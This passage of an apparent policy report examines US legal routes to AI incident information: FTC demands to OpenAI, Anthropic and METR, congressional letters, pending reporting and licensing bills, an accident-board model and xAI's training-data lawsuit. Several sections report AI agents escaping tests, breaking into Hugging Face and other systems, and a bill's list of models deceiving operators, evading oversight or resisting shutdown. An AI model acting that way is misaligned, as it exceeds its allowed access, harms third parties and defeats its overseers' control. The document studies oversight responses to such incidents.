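The study may also lead to enforcement. Ferguson said he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone. Commissioner Mark Meador, in a statement published by the FTC, wrote that "appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries" might follow. Although the FTC accuses no one in the study itself, a company that answers frankly may therefore help the agency choose whom to investigate next.

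### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The New York Post had just revealed the inquiry, and an FTC spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC usually keeps its investigations secret until it brings a case.

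The FTC had opened this investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If so, the break-in at Hugging Face was not the original reason for the investigation, though the FTC soon began investigating the break-in too.

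They also report that the investigation covers METR, which helped assess OpenAI's models after that break-in. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to any legal entity, including an association. It can therefore question a nonprofit such as METR, even though its power to bring cases mainly covers for-profit businesses. METR may hold evidence that would let the FTC check OpenAI's account. But developers might show outside evaluators less if they expect the government to get the evaluators' notes.

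On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC planned to send others to third-party AI organisations. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

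The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC has no general authority over AI safety. It has to show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If a company's records contradict what it advertised about monitoring, the FTC has a deception case much like California's. If a company ran a dangerous test but had promised nothing, the FTC would have a harder case because it would have to prove injury to consumers.

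Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first. A case under the general ban on deception usually ends in an order to stop, and the company pays a civil penalty only if it later breaks the order.

*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. The power to take testimony is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, which does not mention questioning a developer's employees under oath. An FTC lawyer can ask an executive which people knew that the monitoring was off, and then why the test went ahead.

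OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), and used similar language about California's inquiry. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

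The testimony demands went out on the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, and Curi thought the focus on the company seemed to confirm its warning. The evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is weak, since OpenAI received a document demand of similar length. But Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A week before the document demands, the Force responded to an incident involving Anthropic and government systems by announcing that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. An official who chooses which companies to question can choose for political reasons, or appear to. A reporting duty that applies to every developer above a threshold makes both less likely.

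The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings or filed a lawsuit by early December 2026.

### The letters from Congress

House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August 2026 to ask how their systems had escaped. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures, and the letter to Anthropic had 22, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members also asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether the models had evaded safety controls, and asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since. They called for hearings as well.

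A month later Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI. In a letter to Sam Altman that became public on 10 September, he asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October and requested documents about the incident and the company's internal procedures, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its published report.

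On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told both senators that the company had "published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The reply did not address Hawley's complaint about what the report left out. OpenAI may have given him a fuller answer in private.

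#### Why the companies could refuse

Members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer a letter, even if 51 of them sign it. The House and the Senate give the power to compel answers to their committees and subcommittees. In August 2026 the Democrats were the minority in the House, so they chaired no committees and would have needed Republican votes for a subpoena. Hawley's letter was also only a request, but he was in a stronger position because Senate rules allow subcommittees to issue subpoenas. A committee's own rules may still require a vote or the consent of its senior minority member.

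The letters also differ in what could happen to a company that lied. The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a congressional committee or subcommittee has authorised, but not questions from members acting on their own. OpenAI could decline to answer Hawley, but a deliberately false answer could be a crime if the inquiry was an authorised subcommittee investigation. The same answer to the House Democrats probably would not be a crime under that law.

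#### How contempt works

If a company defies a subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to act. There are two practical ways to do so:

- **Criminal contempt.** The chamber refers the case to federal prosecutors. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department may decide not to prosecute.
- **A civil lawsuit.** The chamber, or a committee it authorises, asks a federal court to order compliance. Anyone who disobeys the order is then in contempt of court.

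Each chamber can also have someone arrested on its own authority, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

The civil route can work against a technology company, but slowly. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, for documents about how it screened advertisements for sex. He refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to enforce the subpoena in court. A judge ordered him to comply that August. An AI developer could release several models in the ten months between the subpoena and the order.

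Congress also protects companies' secrets less than the FTC does. A committee can publish what it obtains, so a company under investigation has to negotiate confidentiality with that same committee.

#### The new majority in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control and chair the committees in January 2027. Those who signed the August letters can then ask the new chairs to put the same questions in a subpoena. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so his inquiry will need a Democratic chair's support to threaten to compel answers.

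Criminal contempt will still depend on President Trump's Justice Department. The new chairs could avoid some of these difficulties by asking the FTC for the documents it has obtained from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC Act does not let the agency withhold confidential material from a congressional committee, though the agency must tell the company about the request. A committee might get the documents sooner this way than by suing for them.

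### Whether general powers are enough

These powers reach further than most of the laws written for AI. The FTC can ask about an unreleased model without resolving the dispute over testing that complicates the EU's case, and its questions are not subject to a threshold of harm like California's. A 6(b) order may concern any aspect of a company's business or conduct, so it can also cover a developer that has sold nothing to consumers.

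The FTC could require annual reports from AI companies without a new law. Section 6(b) expressly allows such reports, and the FTC has long used it to collect sales and advertising figures from cigarette makers. It could require the largest AI developers to report each year how many times they lost control of a model, all using the same definition. But a later chairman could drop the requirement, and an annual report would arrive too late to warn anyone about a weakness that attackers were still using.

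The general powers' biggest weakness is that they are slow. The FTC sent its document demands almost three months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, whereas California requires incident reports within days. Like California's subpoena, the federal demands depended on someone else revealing the incidents first.

The staff can judge the answers to some questions better than others. An investigator needs little technical knowledge to compare an advertisement with an internal message in which an employee admitted that the monitoring was off, but much more to decide whether a competent developer would have foreseen the escape. The FTC has an Office of Technology and filed its January 2025 report under that office, but the report was about investments and partnerships. The lead staff on the chatbot study work in the FTC's consumer protection bureau.

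The FTC also lacks a clear right to test a model. A civil investigative demand can cover "tangible things", which might include a drive holding a model's weights, but the FTC's overview does not mention running experiments on what it receives. Congressional staff would find such material even harder to use. Van Hollen's proposal would address this problem better than more written questions, because the information would go to agencies that assess computer security. But he could only make a request, and OpenAI could decide how much to give the agencies.

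## The withdrawn US reporting rule and the bills to replace it

When members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, no federal law written for AI required developers to report test results or safety incidents. An executive order by President Biden had imposed a reporting duty for just under 15 months, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's administration has since mostly asked developers to share information voluntarily. Several members of Congress want to make reporting compulsory again.

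### The 2023 order and the proposed rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. Until the department chose its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

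Developers had to tell the department about:

- training runs they were carrying out or planning, and how they secured them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the developer had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

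The department surveyed companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any plans for the next six months to conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or buy a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

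Under the proposed rule, officials would have learned of a large training run before it began and could have chosen their own questions about it. The rule was less suited to accidents because it had no separate deadline for reporting them. If a model had broken into another company's systems just after its developer answered the department's questions, officials might not have heard about it for months.

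Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalised the rule. His administration argued that Biden's requirements burdened companies and threatened American leadership in AI.

### Doubts about the Defense Production Act

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry to meet military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide it can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

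The Commerce Department had used this section for decades to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Biden's officials argued that the military would depend on AI and needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The Act's definition of national defence also covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which supported their argument.

Critics, including Republican legislators and technology trade groups, replied that Congress had meant the Act to secure supplies, not to regulate the safety of commercial software. A permanent duty to report test results also differs from an occasional survey of an industry's capacity. The government's case was probably stronger for computing clusters than for red-team results, because counting clusters, like counting shipyards, measures an industry's capacity. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked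 the order.

A president who wanted to restore the duty today would face the same objection. An executive order directs federal officials, and can bind private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. The court has since become more sceptical of broad readings of old statutes. It decided in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise powers of great economic and political significance, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

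### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give government agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) in *AI: The Washington Report*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The government uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify.

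A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify. The framework also concerns models that a developer is about to release, so it might not have covered the internal research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, even if the company had taken part in the framework.

Existing law gives participating companies some confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to see government records, exempts confidential commercial information. But these laws do not generally stop one agency from passing information to another, so the Federal Trade Commission might learn of a weakness that a developer had shown to government testers.

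The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing or distributing AI models. This fits the administration's earlier objection that Biden's requirements would hold back American companies. The doubts about the Defense Production Act were another reason to avoid compulsion, since a developer could have challenged a binding order in court.

The administration became more demanding after the summer's break-ins. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trump's Super Intelligence Force followed its October announcement on reporting incidents by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is still largely self-regulation, because the developers hire the auditors and Congress has not set a fine for missing the deadline.

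Companies may nonetheless find it hard to refuse. Hecht and colleagues note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, although the June order disclaimed any such requirement. Such pressure works best on companies that want government contracts. It also leaves developers unsure which requests they can safely decline, and a later president could drop the arrangement.

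### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026), the narrowest of the bills that would make reporting compulsory. It would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries, or less if serious harm was imminent or continuing.

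Developers would have to report much more than California requires. They would report any model that tries to escape human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to a system. They would also report theft of a model's weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. Dangerous capabilities would have to be reported too, such as the ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. This would bring back part of the 2023 duty to report test results.

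Moran's bill would also require developers to report near misses, meaning incidents that were likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and were prevented only by luck or somebody else's action. For example, if a model found a way out of its test environment but a network failure cut it off, the developer would have to report the incident and describe which safeguard had failed. Under the EU official's reading of the AI Act, the Commission would not be entitled to information about that case.

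The bill exempts behaviour that a developer's test was designed to provoke, but only if the model is not in commercial use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in such use. OpenAI might have cited this exemption after the Hugging Face break-in, because it was testing the models' ability to hack. But it had not designed the test to make them attack a real company, and it was already selling one of the models. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in by 28 July, a week after it publicly admitted responsibility.

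The provision on evading oversight may be too broad, because it has no threshold of harm. A coding assistant that tries to open a file without permission arguably "circumvents safeguards", even if the attempt fails and causes no harm. A developer with millions of users might see this every day, and many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to find. The Commerce Secretary could reduce the problem through guidelines, which the bill requires to be clear and to avoid undue burdens.

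The list concerns models more than the people who misuse them. As written, it would not have required OpenAI to report an account like the one it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because a user's descriptions of violent scenarios do not show that the model is out of control or has any of the listed capabilities.

#### Limits on how officials may use a report

The Moran bill would give developers unusually generous legal protections in return for reporting. In civil, criminal and administrative cases, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The same protection would cover material created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against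 it. FOIA and state public-records laws would not apply to the information.

There are three exceptions. Officials could use a report to respond to a danger to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. A developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone proved the case with information obtained independently.

If the bill had been law in 2026 and OpenAI had reported its roughly 80 losses of control, California's attorney general could not have quoted the reports in his complaint. He could still have subpoenaed the test logs, because OpenAI did not create them solely for a report. But OpenAI might have argued that he knew which logs to request only because he had read the reports, and the bill does not make clear whether evidence found that way is independent.

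The ban on using reports to regulate is also hard to reconcile with the exception for public safety. If a report showed that a model could help make a nerve agent, an order restricting the model would both regulate the developer and protect the public. The exception probably allows such an order, but the developer would have grounds to challenge it.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and inspect records, but only to find out whether a developer had complied with the reporting duty. Officials could ask when an engineer first knew about an escape, but they would have a weaker basis for asking why the developer had designed its test environment badly, unless the developer had left that out of its report. The bill would let them require "relevant causal or contextual information" in a report only to the extent that the developer knows it, so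 a developer that never looked for the cause might have little to tell them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the draft, according to LawAI. In July they turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. The clauses described below are from the July bill unless stated otherwise.

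The July bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its four kinds of incident come from California's law, but it counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 24 July at the latest.

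| | Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies planning very large training runs or clusters | Developers of models the Commerce Secretary designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What they report | Plans, security and test results | Incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses | Critical safety incidents. Large developers also summarise risks from internal use |
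| When | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions | Within 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm | Within 72 hours. Summaries every three months |
| Who receives it | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, which informs ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Secrecy | Confidential, unless secrecy would harm national defence | Exempt from public-records laws, and not usable as evidence against the developer | Only officials who need to know may see reports |
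| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | $2 million for each day | $1 million for each day |

Because the penalties accrue daily, a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million under Moran's bill or $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would add duties as developers grow. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Unlike in California, it could change that schedule only with the regulator's agreement. A developer that blacks out part of a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, whereas California requires it only to keep a copy.

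A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The government would license these organisations and check that they were independent of the AI industry. The developer would have to give the organisation access to the unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, and the organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment and see the evidence behind it.

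This last power comes closest to a real investigation. The verification organisation could interview the engineers who ran a failed test, which the EU's AI Office has no stated power to do. But the developer chooses which licensed organisation to hire, and an organisation that wants to keep a client may be reluctant to question it closely, even though the organisation could lose its licence for not following its own inspection plan.

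The July bill's reporting sections have no equivalent to Moran's ban on using reports as evidence. A state attorney general who opted in could receive an incident report and then sue the developer for violating the reporting rules. The bill expressly exempts the verification organisations' reports from FOIA but not incident reports, which would have to depend on FOIA's general protection for commercial secrets.

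#### Staff who speak up, and an office to read the reports

Members of the public, as well as developers, could use the incident reporting mechanism, so an employee could report an incident that a company had hidden. But the July bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* says employees could tell the Under Secretary what they had seen, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". State laws such as California's would still protect some employees.

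Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition and has no section that sets up an office. It charges developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not help much without staff qualified to read the reports.

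#### What happened to the bill

The July bill became H.R. 9925 and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor from Virginia, pushed for a committee to consider amendments in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models.

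Trahan's July bill would have displaced parts of the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her November version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. States could therefore keep demanding their own reports, though a developer might have to describe one incident several times, on different forms and to different deadlines. The November version keeps the verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

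### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

In September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that one of the most promising ideas was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate risks and report them. His MONITOR Act, introduced around the beginning of December, would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill relies on independent verification organisations for the testing, as the FRONTIER Act does.

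Under an ordinary reporting law, officials have to notice that information is missing and then pursue the developer for it, whereas a licensing law lets them refuse approval until they have it, and each week of delay costs the developer sales. But if approval is required only for release, officials have no such leverage over a model that a developer uses only in-house, or one that escapes months before the developer applies.

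The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developers release them or use them internally. The tests would therefore cover some models that are never sold. House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft soon afterwards.

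Evaluators who already worked inside a developer would be well placed to investigate an incident because they would know the test set-up and the people who ran it. They might also see the warning signs without waiting for the developer to decide that an event was reportable. The draft would also let the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could enforce such a limit only with continuous information about a developer's research.

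The plan would need many skilled officials, and CAISI may struggle to supply them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the centre is short of resources and talent and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left. Evaluators who spend years inside one company could also come to share its outlook, so the government would have to rotate them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main provisions would start in September 2028. Congress could easily exempt incident reports from the delay, because collecting them requires little more than a form, a secure address and a few people to read them.

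None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump could veto what they pass. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for a bill to create a voluntary national database of AI flaws, according to Hecht and colleagues. Most of the compulsory schemes did not get that far.

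### The accident-board model

Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board, whose name recalls the National Transportation Safety Board. The transport board depends heavily on the companies it investigates.

After a plane crash, the board names organisations as "parties" to the investigation, because its own staff cannot know every aircraft in detail. The parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. They supply engineers who help examine the wreckage and collect facts. They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings, but only the board analyses the evidence and decides the probable cause.

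In return, the parties learn early what went wrong and can fix it in other aircraft. They also agree not to release information about the investigation without the board's consent. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California, after the company published its own account of the car's data while investigators were still working. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued, and the board could still have subpoenaed what it needed.

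The rule that keeps the board's reports out of damages suits does not generally cover its investigators' factual reports. Victims' lawyers can therefore use the measurements and recorded data, but need their own experts to persuade the court of the cause. Moran based the ban in his bill on this rule but made it considerably broader. It covers the facts in a developer's report as well as the conclusions, and it applies to prosecutors and regulators as well as people seeking damages.

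Like the transport board, the FRONTIER Act uses outside experts with access to a company's staff and systems. But these experts also judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and can refer violations to prosecutors, so an engineer has less reason to be frank with them than with the board.

#### Where the comparison fails

An AI board would need a reporting duty like Moran's, because it cannot investigate an incident that nobody has noticed or reported. Plane crashes are obvious, but some of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing.

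Crash investigators also have flight recorders, because aviation rules require airliners to carry them. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which logs to keep and for how long. Congress could require them to preserve the records of tests and of powerful agents for a fixed period, and to keep a copy of any model involved in an incident. Under the law on cockpit recordings, the National Transportation Safety Board can listen to a whole recording but may publish only the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. An AI board could protect users' privacy by treating their conversations in the same way.

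The party system works partly because the parties have opposing interests. If an aircraft maker blames the pilots, the pilots' union has experts who can reply. But when a model escapes from a test, the developer may be the only organisation that understands how the model works. Hugging Face could have served as a party in July 2026 because it had kept its own evidence, but a small company that had noticed nothing could not have challenged the developer's account. A board could appoint independent researchers or engineers from a rival developer to check that account, though the rival might learn secrets it could use.

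Speed is another problem. The transport board often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. Airliners fly for decades, so its recommendations are still useful when they arrive, but an AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then. An AI board would need to publish urgent warnings within weeks and its full analysis later.

The transport board also relies on the Federal Aviation Administration to turn its recommendations into rules, but no federal regulator has comparable general authority over AI safety. Unless Congress created such a regulator, as the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would, developers could ignore an AI board's recommendations.

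The model suits loss of control better than misuse. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a deliberate crime may have caused a crash, the FBI takes the lead. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, the police would lead the investigation from the start. An AI board could still study why the safeguards failed, but it would have to wait for evidence that prosecutors needed, and the developer's engineers might be unwilling to speak freely while a criminal case was open.

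## xAI's lawsuit over disclosure, and the constitutional limits in the United States

Any federal or state law that makes companies hand over information must comply with the US Constitution. xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, on constitutional grounds. Its main arguments are that the law takes its property and forces it to speak. Legislators wrote AB 2013 mainly for consumers, but developers could make the same arguments against a duty to report safety incidents.

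### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

The law covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, including those released since January 2022. A developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind each system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reproduces much of the court's order, lists the 12 topics the summary must address. They include:

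- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number and types of data points, for which ranges are enough;
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the developer cleaned the data, and why;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence, but LawAI notes that it has no exception for trade secrets. It also sets no penalty. California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta later used against OpenAI, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

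OpenAI's summary lists only broad categories of sources, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. xAI posted a similarly general summary on 30 December 2025. It described the posting as a precaution and said it feared the state would demand more.

### xAI's claims and California's answer

xAI had sued Bonta the day before, on 29 December, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. On 16 January 2026 it asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

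xAI makes three constitutional claims in its motion. It argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets, and that California would be taking them without compensation. In xAI's example, many developers might train a model on court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source of legal data would have an advantage until its competitors heard about it. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, and that the law is too vague because a developer cannot tell whether a high-level summary must be "100 words or 100 pages".

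The vagueness claim weakens the property claim. If nobody knows how much detail the law requires, xAI can't easily show that complying would reveal a secret. The law firm Goodwin (2026) made this point in January, and California has since relied on it, arguing that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On the speech claim, the state told the appeals court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" that gives consumers facts for choosing between AI systems, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

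### The rulings so far

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Lawfare explains that, on the property claim, xAI had not shown that the law's list of topics threatened any actual trade secret.

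Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than political speech. He rejected xAI's argument that California was trying to influence the views its models express. xAI had presented a phrase about biased data as the state's own, but Bernal traced it to a labour federation that supported the bill. He also found that the law was probably clear enough, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty.

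xAI lost on its speech claim because it had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal still found a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so even a win for California would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

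### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The court decided whether such use or disclosure was a taking largely on the basis of what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which depended on the law at the time.

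| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise |
| From October 1978 | Advance notice of when the agency could use or disclose data | No |

xAI began building its models in early 2023, and the AB 2013 bill did not appear until January 2024. It argues that it therefore invested in its datasets expecting the law to protect them. That is a reasonable argument for data it collected in 2023, but a weaker one for anything it acquired after the governor signed the bill in September 2024.

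One difference from Monsanto's case also helps xAI. Monsanto chose to hand over its data in return for permission to sell a dangerous product, while California offers developers no licence or other special benefit in exchange for a summary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as such a benefit, and remarked that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A state could more easily argue that a frontier model is like a pesticide than that an ordinary image generator is, so a safety law limited to frontier models may be easier to defend on this point than AB 2013.

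xAI would prefer the courts to ignore expectations altogether. It argues that publication destroys the right to keep others out, which is the essence of a secret, and that this makes AB 2013 an outright seizure. But disclosure would have destroyed Monsanto's secrets too, and the Supreme Court still asked what the company had expected.

A better precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients. Tobacco companies had to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists. The court thought publication could let competitors copy the brands. But such a list reveals much more than "public internet data", and xAI has not shown that California requires anything comparable.

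A company that proves a taking may receive only money. In *Monsanto*, the court refused to block the federal law because the company could sue the government for compensation. xAI argues that California has provided no way to compensate it. A federal reporting duty would therefore be harder to block as a taking than a state one.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. How much a government must prove to override it depends on which of these tests the court applies:

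- strict scrutiny, under which the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and which few laws survive;
- intermediate scrutiny, under which a law on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary;
- the *Zauderer* test, under which a factual and uncontroversial disclosure need only be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

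The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose that they might.

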